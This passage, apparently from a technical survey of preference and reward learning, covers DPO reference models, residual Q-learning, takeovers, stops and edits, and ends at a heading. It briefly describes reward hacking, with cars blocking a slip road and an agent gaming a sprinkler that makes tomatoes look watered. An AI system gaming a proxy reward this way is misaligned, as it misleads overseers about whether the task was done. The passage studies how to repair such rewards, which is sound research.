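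Rafailov and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, any reward can take this form with any given reference model, up to a constant for each prompt. The reference model therefore doesn't restrict which preferences DPO can represent, but it does affect the resulting policy. Suppose that people prefer B to A 80% of the time, B to C 67% of the time and C to A 67% of the time. With β = 1 and π0 as the reference, DPO with unlimited data would learn the policy (0.3, 0.6, 0.1). With a second model, (0.2, 0.2, 0.6), as the reference, it would learn the same implicit reward from the same comparisons, but the policy would be about (0.09, 0.36, 0.55).

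In real models, the policy and the implicit reward often disagree. In *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024) trained two models of about 7 billion parameters on pairs of answers scored by GPT-4. They measured how often the better answer in held-out pairs had the higher implicit reward, and how often it had the higher probability.

| Setting | Mistral: implicit reward | Mistral: policy | Tulu 2: implicit reward | Tulu 2: policy |
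|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | – | 43.5% | – | 43.9% |
| β = 0.1 | 71.8% | 49.5% | 77.3% | 46.2% |
| β = 0.01 | 75.1% | 60.5% | 75.8% | 60.5% |
| β = 0.005 | 76.6% | 70.4% | 75.0% | 68.0% |

At β = 0.1, a common setting in earlier work, the accuracies of the two rankings for Tulu 2 are 31 percentage points apart, so the rankings must differ on at least 31% of pairs. Reading log π as the objective would therefore reverse many judgements that the training had captured. A smaller β brings the rankings closer, but at β = 0.005 Mistral's benchmark score fell and Tulu 2's output degenerated. These figures compare each model with GPT-4's scores, so they don't measure how many of the base model's tendencies a human user would endorse.

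Liu and colleagues also removed the reference model, leaving log π alone as the reward. They prove that this is equivalent to maximising reward with an entropy bonus. Without the reference model, the Mistral model scored 12.8 on an instruction-following benchmark, compared with 16.3 for DPO, and its answers were about twice as long. The score rose to 20.3 with a stronger reference model from the same family, but fell to 15.4 with an even stronger one from another family. The reference model evidently helps training, but it could do so by adding stability as easily as by providing information about what people want.

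In *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) work out when the best policy under a KL penalty ranks two replies as the person does. The gap in log-probability between the preferred and rejected replies under that policy equals the base model's gap plus 1/β times the reward gap. If the base model favours the rejected reply strongly enough, the new policy still favours it. In the earlier example, the stock greeting had 90% probability under the base model, and a reward gap of 2 with β = 1 was not quite enough to put the personal greeting ahead. That would require β below about 0.91.

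Yang and colleagues conclude that DPO is equivalent to reinforcement learning from human feedback only if the best policy ranks the replies people prefer above the ones they reject. Otherwise, they argue, DPO optimises for an advantage over the reference model, and its loss can fall while the policy still favours rejected replies. They are right about this second point, which matters to anyone who expects a fine-tuned model to follow the comparisons. Their claim about equivalence seems too strong. With unlimited comparisons that follow the Bradley–Terry model, DPO's loss is lowest exactly where the implicit reward gaps match the true ones. The policy at that minimum is the same one KL-penalised training reaches, even on pairs where it favours the rejected reply. Yang and colleagues' own method adds constraints that push the policy to rank the preferred reply first, which in effect gives a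 person's comparison priority over the base model's ranking.

DPO learns from comparisons between replies. Under the Bradley–Terry assumptions, these comparisons give differences in U directly, whichever model produced the replies, so we can rank the replies without dividing U into a base objective and a correction. If our data is a changed policy instead, U is mixed with whatever the base model contributed, and we have to decide how much of that contribution the person wanted. With either kind of data, the division also matters when developers use d apart from its original base model.

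### Three objections

The problem remains even if the base model has no objective, because the formula for d uses only log π0. In that case, λ is the weight that the model's log-probabilities should have in a description of what the person wants.

Work that extracts rewards from language models doesn't settle that weight. *Generalist Reward Models* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) links next-token training to inverse reinforcement learning, as Wulfmeier and colleagues did, and *Beyond Imitation* (Li, Vu and colleagues, 2025) does the same for fine-tuning on demonstrations. To train further on the extracted reward, Li, Vu and colleagues had to choose between log π (λ = 0 in the separation argument) and log π minus the log-probabilities of a half-trained version of the same model (λ = 1). They chose the second to make training more stable and to remove a bias towards short replies, which arises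 because log-probabilities are never positive and the reward adds them up. The resulting models beat the originals on instruction-following tests, so the choice was good for that purpose, but those results don't show what anyone's objective was.

The corrected policy is all we need if the aim is to reproduce π1 in the same setting, since every λ gives the same policy. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a blog post that follows up Armstrong and Mindermann's work on inferring preferences, makes a similar point about physics, where we can use either of two theories if they will always make identical predictions. The post contrasts this with preferences.

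The contrast is clear when developers replace the base model. Suppose they move the correction term to the second model above, with probabilities (0.2, 0.2, 0.6), and weight that model's log-probabilities by the same λ. The new policy omits the greeting 10% of the time if λ = 0 and about 55% of the time if λ = 1, even though both versions of d fitted the original record perfectly. Reuse also has practical problems. Yang and colleagues cite evidence that DPO's implicit rewards generalise considerably worse than separately trained reward models when the data change.

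Under the Bradley–Terry assumptions, enough comparisons would identify U up to a scale and a constant for each prompt, and a direct comparison of A with C would settle the unresolved sign in the example. But the comparisons have to cover the replies in question. A company that has only edited drafts, or a model fine-tuned on data that has since been lost, has evidence about a changed policy rather than these comparisons. Even complete knowledge of U would not determine which part of it to carry over to another base model, because λ would still be a free parameter.

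### When the person's way of choosing is also unknown

The separation argument assumes that we know how objectives produce behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop that assumption and reach a more pessimistic result. They describe a person by a reward function and a planner, a rule that turns any reward function into a policy, but observers see only the policy.

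For any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. One such planner produces the observed policy whatever the reward is. Someone who replaces every stock greeting might therefore prefer stock greetings but be very bad at getting what they want. Watching the person in more environments may not help, because a planner can account for their behaviour in all of them.

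A natural response is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward together. They show that, in any reasonable programming language, three absurd explanations are close to the simplest possible:

- The person wants nothing and just follows the policy.
- The person gets a reward for doing exactly what they do, and pursues it perfectly.
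- The person gets a penalty for doing exactly what they do, and pursues the worst outcome perfectly.

They also show that reversing the signs of both the planner and the reward leaves the policy unchanged and the program about the same length. Simplicity therefore can't reliably distinguish someone who wants a thing from someone who wants to avoid it and always fails. They conclude that we need normative assumptions, their term for assumptions about what people are likely to want or what counts as a mistake. People make such assumptions about one another all the time, and often agree on them.

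Critics reply that the same argument would make simplicity useless in physics, a conclusion few people accept. We could also explain the history of the universe by an empty starting point and a single law that lists everything that ever happens. The critics add that a sensible account of a person may be complex and still be the shortest way to generate their behaviour. The absurd explanations might then be slightly longer, since they have to contain the behaviour that the sensible account generates.

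This reply does expose a weak point in Armstrong and Mindermann's argument. They present the claim that sensible explanations are more complex than absurd ones as a conjecture, and support it mostly with qualitative arguments. For example, a sensible account has to specify how strongly irrelevant numbers sway what someone will pay for chocolate or wine, and that this is a bias and not a taste. But the reply doesn't affect the proof that any reward fits some planner, and it leaves little reason to trust simplicity to settle the reward's sign, since reversing the sign barely changes the length of the description. In physics, two theories that always predict the same events are equally useful for prediction, but a system that acts for someone has to know which outcomes they would welcome.

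Armstrong and Mindermann leave the planner unknown, so any reward remains possible. The separation argument fixes the planner as soft-optimal and leaves only λ unknown, so it can still show that the personal greeting comes first. If people correct in ways that the softmax rule doesn't describe, for example by leaving a bad sentence unchanged because they are tired, the planner is unknown again and the bounds on d may be wrong.

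Choosing the λ that gives the simplest d does not resolve the ambiguity either. A person may change nothing on most prompts, so that π1 = π0 there. The formula then reduces to d = (α − λ)·log π0 + c(x), and setting λ = α makes d constant on each of those prompts. This gives the shortest description of what the corrections changed, but the description is equally short whether the person approved of the unchanged replies or never read them.

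## Learning the correction while the base objective stays unknown

Developers can train a policy for U = ω·r0 + d without inferring r0. They need the base policy's probabilities, a correction term d and a chosen base weight λ. *Residual Q-Learning* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2023) derives a method for multi-step tasks in which a designer writes d by hand. Later researchers inferred d from people's takeovers, or learned what to add to a hand-written reward.

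### How the base objective drops out

Q-learning algorithms estimate the value of each action, Q(s, a), by adjusting their estimates until they satisfy the Bellman equation, which is the earlier definition of an action's value. For a soft-optimal base policy with temperature α0, it is:

Q0(s, a) = r0(s, a) + γ·E[V0(s′)]

Here V0(s′), the value of the next state, is α0·log Σ exp(Q0(s′, a′)/α0), summed over the actions a′. As before, Q0 = α0·log π0 + V0. A policy that is soft-optimal for the intended objective, with temperature α, satisfies a similar equation:

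Q(s, a) = ω·r0(s, a) + d(s, a) + γ·E[V(s′)]

Li and colleagues define the residual value Q_R as Q − ω·Q0, the new value minus the weighted base value. The base objective then disappears in three steps:

1. Subtract ω times the base equation from the new one. The term ω·r0 cancels, leaving Q_R(s, a) = d(s, a) + γ·E[V(s′) − ω·V0(s′)].
2. Write Q as Q_R + λ·log π0 + ω·V0, where λ = ω·α0. The last part is the same for every action in a state, so V(s′) equals ω·V0(s′) plus a term that contains only Q_R and λ·log π0.
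3. Substitute this for V(s′). The two copies of ω·V0(s′) cancel.

The result is an equation without r0:

Q_R(s, a) = d(s, a) + γ·E[α·log Σ exp((Q_R(s′, a′) + λ·log π0(a′|s′))/α)]

The new policy chooses each action with probability proportional to exp((Q_R + λ·log π0)/α).

In the earlier two-state example, the base policy took action a 62% of the time, a led to state t, and γ was 0.5. Suppose a designer adds a penalty of 2 to the only action in t, with λ = α = 1. The residual value is −2 in t, 0.5 × (−2) = −1 for a, and 0 for b. Multiplying the base probabilities of a and b by exp(−1) and 1, then normalizing, gives a probability of 38% for a. Adding the penalty to either the original rewards or the shaped ones also gives 38%, so the result doesn't depend on which of them is the true r0.

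The derivation requires a soft-optimal base policy, a known temperature α0 and a chosen weight ω. Li and colleagues point out that α0 is usually unavailable, but since it appears only in the product λ = ω·α0, they tune λ directly as a training setting. The developer therefore chooses the quantity that the corrections do not determine. In the example, λ = 2 would raise the probability of a to 50%, and λ = 3 would return it to 62%, its value without the penalty.

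Li and colleagues tested the method in four simulations. They trained the base policies themselves, then withheld the rewards they had used from the algorithm. In a highway simulation, the base policy drove fast and safely in any lane, and the added reward favoured the rightmost one. On a scale from 0 for the leftmost lane to 1 for the rightmost, the car's average position rose from 0.46 to 0.97, and the success rate stayed at 97%. A policy trained on both rewards also averaged 0.97. In a parking simulation, the added reward penalised touching the edges of the space. The share of attempts without a touch rose from 58% to 96%, and the success rate stayed at about 99%.

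The results were weaker when the base policy was only an imitation of the trained one. The imitator parked successfully 71% of the time, and adding the correction raised this to 84%, with no touches in 66% of attempts. The method treats log π0 as an exact record of the base objective, so it inherits the imitator's mistakes. Li and colleagues add that the base policy must give good guidance in the states that the new policy visits, even though it may rarely have reached them.

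Li and colleagues also tried a common shortcut, which penalises divergence from π0 at each update but computes values from d alone. It did much worse on parking, because those values are correct only if the agent pursues only d from the next step on. In theory, developers could instead train on the reward d + λ·log π0, which Wang and colleagues later adopted. Li and colleagues prove that this is equivalent to their method, but a standard algorithm using this reward failed to solve the parking task.

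### Inferring the correction from takeovers

Chen, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *MEREQ*, consider the case in which nobody has written d. A person watches a robot or a simulated car, takes control when they dislike what it is doing, and hands control back when they are satisfied. The paper's method, MEReQ, uses this model of the person's objective:

r_expert = r + θ·f

Here r is the unknown base objective, f is a list of measurable features, such as whether the car is in the right lane, and θ contains a weight for each feature. In terms of the earlier equation, ω = 1 and d = θ·f.

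Chen and colleagues assume that people choose between stretches of behaviour by the softmax rule, applied to total reward. The log-likelihood of the recorded takeovers ξ is then:

L(θ) = Σ [r(ξ) + θ·f(ξ) − log Z(θ)]

Z(θ) has the same role as Z(x) in the KL formula. To fit θ, they follow the gradient, which is the direction in which L rises fastest. The term r(ξ) does not contain θ, so its derivative is zero. The derivative of log Z(θ) is the average of the features under the policy that is soft-optimal for r + θ·f. This gives:

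gradient = Σ [f(ξ) − E[f under the current policy]]

Suppose that the person spends 60% of a takeover in the right lane and the current policy would spend 30% there. The gradient is positive, so the weight on the right lane rises. If the task were a single choice of lane, with a temperature of 1, the weight would settle at 1.25, which turns odds of 3 to 7 into odds of 3 to 2. The average under the current policy still depends on r, but developers can train that policy by residual Q-learning and count its features in a simulator. They never have to calculate r. (An emergency stop with no takeover would provide no stretch of behaviour whose features they could count.)

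The procedure is a loop:

1. Start with θ = 0 and the base policy.
2. Run the current policy under supervision and record the takeovers.
3. Stop if the person controls less than a set share of the steps, such as 5%.
4. Otherwise, alternate small changes to θ with updates to the policy until the gradient is close to zero, then collect more takeovers.

Chen and colleagues tested MEReQ on highway driving and on pushing a wine bottle to a goal with a robot arm. The base driving policy's reward was −0.5 for a collision and up to 0.4 for speed. The expert's reward also included up to 0.5 for keeping to the right. In the bottle task, the expert also wanted the arm to push the bottle near its base, so that it was less likely to tip over. Most tests used synthetic experts, which were policies trained on the expert's reward, with 8 random seeds per method. Chen and colleagues also ran 3 trials per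 method with a human, who supervised a simulated car and a real robot arm.

The table gives the average number of expert-controlled steps needed to bring takeovers below 5% of all steps. The alternative, full inverse reinforcement learning, fits all of r_expert from the takeovers.

| Task | MEReQ | Full inverse RL, starting from the base policy | Full inverse RL, starting from a random policy |
|---|---|---|---|
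| Highway, synthetic expert | 2,252 | 4,330 | 4,363 |
| Bottle, synthetic expert | 2,342 | 2,976 | 5,298 |
| Highway, human | 654 | 1,270 | 2,482 |
| Bottle, human | 423 | 564 | 879 |

MEReQ needed the fewest steps in every row, although its confidence interval in the simulated bottle task overlaps with that of full inverse reinforcement learning from the same start. The average reward in that task was −115.9 for the expert, −140.5 for MEReQ, −157.5 for a method that only imitated the takeovers, and −214.1 for full inverse reinforcement learning from the same start.

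The residual form accounts for only part of MEReQ's improvement over full inverse reinforcement learning. The full version of MEReQ also treats most of the steps before a takeover as approved. Without that assumption, its reward was −184.7, so the assumption accounts for about 60% of the improvement.

None of these figures compares the fitted θ with the true one. In the human trials, the instructions specified the preference by telling participants to keep the car in the right lane where possible, and to intervene when the arm did not aim for the bottom of the bottle. These trials therefore show that MEReQ can quickly teach a policy a preference that its designers had anticipated, but they don't test whether it can discover what someone wants.

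### Why the weights have a single answer

Many correction terms fit the same corrected policy, yet MEReQ produces one θ. We can see why from the earlier formula for a single choice, d = α·log π1 − λ·log π0 + c(x). If the temperatures are known, setting ω to 1 determines λ and leaves only the constant c(x) free. MEReQ then writes d as a weighted sum of the listed features, with weights θ. These weights are unique unless some combination of the features takes the same value for every option.

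A short, correct list of features could replace the assumption about ω. With more options to compare, the corrected probabilities provide more equations, so developers could estimate λ along with θ. This would fail if log π0 were a combination of the features, since the same behaviour could then be attributed to either log π0 or the features. MEReQ relies on both assumptions, and the synthetic experts satisfy both because Chen and colleagues made each expert by adding a feature to the full base reward.

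Either assumption can fail without an obvious warning. The two cases below are constructed for illustration, with all temperatures set to 1.

Suppose the base policy uses the left, middle and right lanes 60%, 30% and 10% of the time, because the left lane is fastest. The only feature is lane position, scored 0, 0.5 and 1 from left to right. The person has no preference between lanes but cares half as much about the base objective as the base policy does, so ω = 0.5. They use the lanes 47%, 33% and 19% of the time. If ω is fixed at 1, the best fit is θ = 0.86, which wrongly suggests that the person clearly prefers the right lane. This fit predicts 46%, 36% and 18%, which is so close to the person's actual lane use that detecting the error would take many observations.

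Suppose roadworks make the right lane fastest and reverse the base policy's percentages. The person would use the right lane 47% of the time, but the fitted objective predicts 72%. Estimating λ as well would have given the correct answer here, λ = 0.5 and θ = 0, because three lanes provide two gaps for two unknowns, but this works only if the feature list is complete.

**The list omits what the person cares about.** Suppose ω really is 1 and the person gives driving behind a lorry a score of −1, but the list contains only lane position. On a two-lane road where lorries always keep right, the base policy uses each lane half the time and the person uses the right lane 27% of the time. A weight of −1 on the right lane fits this perfectly. But on a road where lorries keep left, the person would use the right lane 73% of the time, and the fitted objective still predicts 27%.

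Adding lorries to the list of features would not be enough, because in the original record a lorry is present exactly when the car is in the right lane. Any two weights for these features that add up to −1 therefore fit the record equally well. The developers would need takeovers from roads where the two features vary separately. A longer list is less likely to omit the real reason for a correction, but it requires more varied data to tell the possible reasons apart.

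### Starting from a reward that somebody wrote

Sometimes the starting reward is known because a designer wrote it. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) starts with such a reward, called a proxy because it captures the designer's aim only roughly. In one of the paper's simulations, the proxy rewards high average speed on a motorway, and the best policy for it makes self-driving cars block the slip road so that nobody can merge.

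Preference-Based Reward Repair models the true reward as the proxy reward plus a correction g, and trains a neural network to represent g. In each round, it trains a policy on the current corrected reward. A person then compares this policy's runs with runs from a reference policy, such as one trained to imitate a few human demonstrations.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues note that a comparison usually doesn't determine a unique correction. Suppose the proxy gives runs A, B and C scores of 5, 3 and 4, and the person prefers B to A. Raising B to 6 would satisfy the comparison and rank B first overall. Lowering A to 2 would also satisfy it, but would rank C first.

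The method adds penalties to the usual Bradley–Terry fit. They favour lowering A's reward, because proxies tend to fail by rewarding bad behaviour too generously, and they discourage changing the reward where the proxy already agrees with the person. Lowering A's reward also makes the next policy try C, which nobody has judged yet. The penalties weaken as comparisons accumulate, in case this assumption about the proxy is wrong.

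The experiments tested the method on motorway traffic, pandemic lockdowns, insulin doses and a small grid world in which an agent waters tomatoes. A simulated person made between 361 and 6,241 comparisons per round, depending on the task. Over 9 seeds, the method significantly outperformed every alternative in at least one round in all the tasks except traffic. No alternative significantly outperformed it in any task after the first round.

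The repaired reward is not necessarily the true one. When Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues trained new insulin policies on it for much longer than before, performance eventually fell. They also describe a simple case in which the method stops too early. Suppose the person prefers the new policy's choice to the reference policy's. The proxy reward ranks the two choices the same way, so the method makes no further correction, even if a third option whose proxy reward is too low is better than both.

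*Residual Reward Models* (Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues, 2025) uses the same sum for robot control. The known part can be a hand-written rule of thumb, code written by the language model GPT-5, or a reward learned from demonstrations. A network learns the residual from comparisons, taking the known reward as an input and producing an output between −1 and 1. On a button-pressing task, success levelled off at 20% when a reward learned from demonstrations was fine-tuned, but reached 100% when that reward was kept fixed and an addition to it was learned.

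In 8 simulated tasks with 10 seeds each, a known starting reward made learning faster and more resistant to wrong comparisons. With 10% of the comparisons wrong, a robot with a hand-written starting reward pressed a button successfully 98.8% of the time, against 16.0% for a method without one. With 15% wrong, the figures fell to 46.0% and 2.3%. On a real arm that had to pick up a block and carry it to a target, policies trained for 800,000 simulated steps succeeded 95% of the time with a starting reward and never without one. On an easier pushing task, the success rates were 95% with a starting reward and 90% without.

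Most of these comparisons came from a script that knew the true reward. Five volunteers also made 400 comparisons for a window-opening task, and the robot again learned faster with a starting reward. The volunteers could see each clip's total reward as a guide, so this was an easier test than one that relied on their unaided judgement.

Cao and colleagues reversed the sign of the hand-written reward, so that it favoured the wrong behaviour, and the robot still reached 100% success on the tasks they tried. The comparisons provided evidence about the total U, and the residual changed to cancel the reversed reward. So even when a starting reward helps a robot learn faster, the robot's success doesn't show that the reward was part of what the person wanted.

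A bad starting reward can still prevent learning if the agent never tries anything worth comparing. In the tomato task, the proxy rewards visits to a sprinkler that makes dry tomatoes look watered. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues trained an agent there with a version of the residual reward model, and the agent kept heading for the sprinkler. Only the agent's own runs were compared, so the model learned about the tomatoes on the way but not about the rest of the grid. Their own method avoided this by including runs from the reference policy, but it also failed to find a near-optimal policy when they replaced the proxy with a random network.

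Knowing the starting reward has three advantages over knowing only π0. First, the designer can set the weight ω to 1 and let d absorb any disagreement, instead of estimating ω from the person's preferences. Comparisons then identify d to the same extent that they identify U, because d is U minus the known reward. Second, the designer can calculate the starting reward in a new environment without assuming that any policy was soft-optimal. In the two-state example, log π0 gave the wrong answer once the environment changed. Third, the known reward supplies a default where there are no comparisons, although that default is only as good as the designer's guess.

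Developers of a fine-tuned language model have only part of this knowledge, because the model's behaviour combines the reward used in fine-tuning with the pretrained model's probabilities. They can inspect that reward and repair it with comparisons, as Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues do, but they must still decide how much weight to give the pretrained model's probabilities.

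## What an edit, a takeover, a stop or a comparison implies

Developers also have to decide what each correction implies about U, whatever weight they give the base model. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) give a general method in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*. Developers list the options the person could have chosen and match each one to the behaviour it would have led to. They then assume that the chosen option leads to behaviour at least as good, by the person's own objective, as the behaviour from any other option. If people make errors, the softmax rule over the same options replaces this inequality.

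| Correction | Options | Constraint on U |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | Halt, or let the model carry on | U(the run so far, then nothing) ≥ U(the run the model would have completed) |
| Takeover | The person's continuation, or the model's | U(person's continuation) ≥ U(model's planned continuation) |
| Edit | Every text the person could turn the draft into | U(edited text) − effort ≥ U(any other text) − effort of reaching it |
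| Comparison | The outputs shown | U(chosen output) ≥ U(rejected output) |

The effort of editing is an addition to the approach of Jeon and colleagues. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) still models stops and physical corrections much as they did.

When U is a weighted sum of features, each inequality divides the set of possible weights in two and rules out one side. In an example from Jeon and colleagues, a robot can reach its goal by crossing a rug or by going around it. Someone who prefers the route around the rug rules out every choice of weights that makes crossing it good. The weight on reaching the goal stays undetermined, because both routes reach the goal.

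The list of options is often the least reliable part of the inference. Developers choose the options in a comparison, but for other corrections they have to guess which alternatives the person had in mind. Jeon and colleagues warn that a wrong guess can worsen the reward estimate. For example, someone who stops an email assistant compares sending nothing with the email they expected, which may not be the one the assistant would have sent.

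### Stops

A stop implies that halting was better than what the person expected to happen next, but it doesn't show what the model should have done instead. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa, 2026) works out how much a policy can learn from stops alone.

A policy's visitation distribution is the share of time it spends taking each action in each state, with later steps discounted. If policies can randomise freely, the possible distributions form a polytope, a flat-sided shape like a polygon or a cube. A supervisor's stopping rule gives each action in each state a probability of being stopped, so a policy's stop rate is the average of these probabilities, weighted by its visitation distribution. The distributions with the lowest stop rate form one face of the polytope, which may be a side, an edge or a single corner.

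Suppose a spacecraft chooses once between crashing, hovering and landing. Its policy is then a point in a triangle with one corner for each option. If the supervisor stops only crashes, the policies that avoid stops form the edge between hovering and landing. If the supervisor also stops hovering, only the landing corner remains.

Pronovost and colleagues measure how informative a stopping rule is by the largest difference in true reward between two policies on the face. If landing is worth 100 points and hovering is worth 0, the difference is 100 along the edge and 0 at the corner. When the difference is small, any policy that avoids stops is good enough, even if many reward functions still fit the record. Calculating the difference requires the true reward, so researchers can do it in a simulation but not from a log of a real person's stops.

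The paper's main example is Lunar Lander, a simulation in which a craft must touch down on a landing area. A rule stopped the craft if it was descending too fast near the ground. RLIF, an earlier method, trains a policy only to avoid stops. The policy it trained avoided them by staying away from the ground, so it never landed.

Pronovost and colleagues' own method, Residual Intervention Fine-Tuning (RIFT), landed successfully under the same rule. It uses residual Q-learning with a reward of −1 for each stop, plus a small multiple of log π0. In the terms used earlier, the stops supply d and the developers choose λ. As λ approaches zero, the policy avoids every stop it can, and log π0 determines which of the remaining policies is chosen. In the one-choice example, suppose the base policy crashes 50% of the time, hovers 10% and lands 40%. Ruling out crashes leaves a policy that hovers 20% of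 the time and lands 80%. Only an entropy bonus affects RLIF's choice between hovering and landing, so it would do each half the time.

RIFT also succeeded more often than RLIF when the supervisor was unreliable. When each stop came 32 steps late, RIFT succeeded in 99% of runs and RLIF in 1%. When the supervisor missed 99% of the stops that were due, RIFT succeeded in 95% of runs and RLIF in 20%. False alarms lowered RIFT's success rate more, because each one ends a run and hides what would have followed. With a false alarm in 99% of runs, RIFT succeeded 61% of the time and RLIF 59%.

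The way developers record a stop also affects what the policy learns. If training treats a stop as the end of the task, the policy loses the reward it would have collected afterwards. Pronovost and colleagues found that a policy trained this way learned to avoid stops even when they carried no penalty, and its success rate collapsed. They therefore recorded each stop as a break in the data, after which the task would have continued.

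The benefit of log π0 depends on what the base policy has already learned. In most of the tests, the base policy had imitated an expert trained on the true reward, so log π0 was likely to help. By contrast, Pronovost and colleagues trained a base policy on the stop signal alone. It succeeded almost half the time, but RIFT barely changed that rate because log π0 contained no information about the task beyond what the stops had already supplied.

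They also prove that if a face contains more than one visitation distribution, any policy chosen from it is worse than another on the face for some reward. Using log π0 to choose therefore assumes that the person approves of the base model's habits wherever they didn't stop it. All the supervisors were simulated, so these experiments can't show how often real people approve.

### Takeovers

A takeover shows what the person would do instead, as well as that they object to what the model is doing. It implies that they preferred their own continuation to the model's, starting from the position at that moment. MEReQ made the stronger assumption that the person chose among all possible stretches of behaviour by the softmax rule. The weaker interpretation is safer because a good recovery may be nothing like what the person wanted in the first place, as when a driver who wanted a smooth journey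 swerves to avoid a lorry.

In *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026) applied the weaker interpretation to 876 corrections from 120 people who supervised a robot arm as it picked up and placed objects. They inferred preferences from both the content and the timing of each correction. For content, they assumed that the corrected path was better than the planned one, either as a whole or at each of 30 matched points. For timing, they assumed that the value of the robot's behaviour fell at every step until the person intervened. Another version let the value rise to a peak before it fell.

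Nobody can observe a person's values directly, so Wang and Fitzgerald tested the fitted values on two problems with checkable answers: inferring the task's goal position and forecasting the time until the person intervened. The table gives the errors from the runs they used to choose between versions. The goal error is a KL divergence from the correct answer.

| Source of preferences | Error in inferring the goal | Error in forecasting the takeover |
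|---|---|---|
| Content, whole path | 0.70 | 1.12 s |
| Content, point by point | 0.07 | 1.18 s |
| Timing, steady fall | 0.16 | 0.94 s |
| Timing, peak and then fall | 0.24 | 1.11 s |

The content of a correction predicted the goal better than its timing did, but timing was better at predicting the next takeover. A model that combined the two was not significantly worse on either task than the better source alone, and it worked about as well for people whose corrections were not in the training data.

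These results depend on the training procedure and the form of the value function, as well as the corrections. Training used the true goals of past tasks, so the test doesn't show that takeovers would reveal a goal that nobody had labelled. When the value had to be a weighted sum of features, the error for point-by-point content rose from 0.07 to 1.57.

Treating a correction as the ideal action can be harmful. Singh, Caniot and colleagues (2026), in *When, Where, and What to Correct*, had a person nudge a humanoid robot's arm with a hand controller during 8 to 10 runs of each of three tasks. They trained one policy to copy the nudges. Their method, Adaptive Residual Correction (ARC), uses the nudges only to learn when to adjust the base policy and in which directions to explore. It then learns the adjustment itself from a reward for completing the task. The table gives the number of successes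 in 12 trials.

| Task | Base policy alone | Copying the nudges | ARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stacking trays | 7 | 3 | 12 |
| Inserting a marker into a groove | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| Stacking cups | 2 | 3 | 8 |

Copying the nudges did worse than no correction on the trays and only slightly better on the other tasks. Singh and colleagues point out that a nudge can be sensible at the time and still disturb another object later. A nudge shows that the person preferred that movement to the planned one, but copying it assumes that no other movement was better.

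The comparison with ARC is not entirely fair, because ARC had a task reward and extra practice. ARC was also limited to adjusting the arm in two or three combinations of joint movements, while the copying policy could move all seven joints freely. To check whether this limit explained the difference, Singh and colleagues trained another copying policy with the same limit. Its typical adjustment was still 3.7 times as large as ARC's, and along the main direction the two policies pushed the same way only 38% of the time. The researchers did not compare how well these two policies performed the tasks.

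The timing of a nudge was also informative. Singh and colleagues trained one detector on moments during a nudge and another on the five moments before it. In 10 runs without a person, the detector trained on the moments before a nudge switched on every time. The one trained on moments during a nudge never did, because the person had already changed the situation in its training examples.

### Edits

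An edit also replaces the model's output with something the person prefers, but the effort of editing limits how far they go. Suppose that turning a draft y into a text z costs the person k·c(y, z), where c is the number of words changed and k is how much they mind changing one. If they choose the text y′ that maximises U minus this cost, then for every other text z:

U(z) − U(y′) ≤ k·[c(y, z) − c(y, y′)]

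This derivation assumes that the person considers every possible text and weighs the effort correctly.

Let k be 1 point, and suppose the person replaces the stock greeting with a 7-word edit. Putting the draft in place of z shows that the edited email is at least 7 points better than the draft. An email with a different greeting that needed an 8-word edit can be at most 1 point better than the edited email, but a completely different email that needed a 120-word edit could be up to 113 points better. The edit therefore sets a tight limit on how much better texts close to the draft can be, and a very loose one for distant texts. This fits Baumler and colleagues' finding that edited texts stayed closer to the model's style than to the person's own.

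We also need to know k, which is how much the person minds the effort. The edit distance that Gao and colleagues use counts the changed tokens, so it measures c but not k. If the person is in a hurry and k is 2, the same edit implies a gain of at least 14 points.

*Online Structured Prediction via Coactive Learning* (2012) makes the weaker assumption that people look for an improvement only among the options they consider. An edit then implies nothing about texts they didn't consider.

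Misra and colleagues compare three ways of learning from edits: imitating the edited text, treating it as preferred to the draft, and treating the size of the edit as a penalty to minimize. Their theory shows that imitation can leave an error that more data would not remove, because the edited texts themselves can fall short of the best policy. Let p be the lowest probability, across all drafts, that the person turns a draft directly into the ideal reply. Under their assumptions, one round of editing reduces the distance between the distribution of texts and the best policy to at most 1 − p times its original value. If the base policy starts at a distance of 0.5 and p is 0.3, the edited texts could still be 0.35 away. Learning from the comparison between draft and edit can in theory reach the best policy, provided the data cover the relevant replies.

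To test this, Misra and colleagues simulated the user with a language model, as Gao and colleagues had. They compared a "strong" user, who applied every hidden preference in each edit, with a "weak" user, who had the same preferences and the same ideal reply but applied only some of the preferences. The table shows how much a strong user had to edit the trained model's replies, as a fraction of their length.

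| Training method | Summaries, strong user's edits | Summaries, weak user's edits | Emails, strong user's edits | Emails, weak user's edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Imitating the edited text | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Preferring it to the draft (DPO) | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Both together | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |

As the theory predicts, imitation did much worse on summaries when the edits were partial. But DPO on the strong user's summaries did worse than no training, despite its theoretical guarantee. Combining the two methods worked best for summaries but not for emails.

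The guarantee for DPO relies on the earlier assumption that people edit y into y′ more often than the reverse in exact proportion to how good the two texts are. The effort model gives a reason to doubt this. Suppose someone is indifferent between replies A and B, and a third reply, C, is 2 points better than either. Changing A into B or B into A takes 3 points of effort, A into C takes 1, and B into C takes 4. Under the softmax rule with a temperature of 1, the person changes B into A 4.2% of the time but A into B only 1.3% of the time, because from A they usually go to C. With equal numbers of A and B drafts, the Bradley–Terry formula would put A 1.2 points ahead of B.

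Measuring success by the amount of editing has a similar weakness to measuring it by the number of stops. A reply that is better than every text close to it needs no edits, even if a completely different reply would be far better.

### Comparisons

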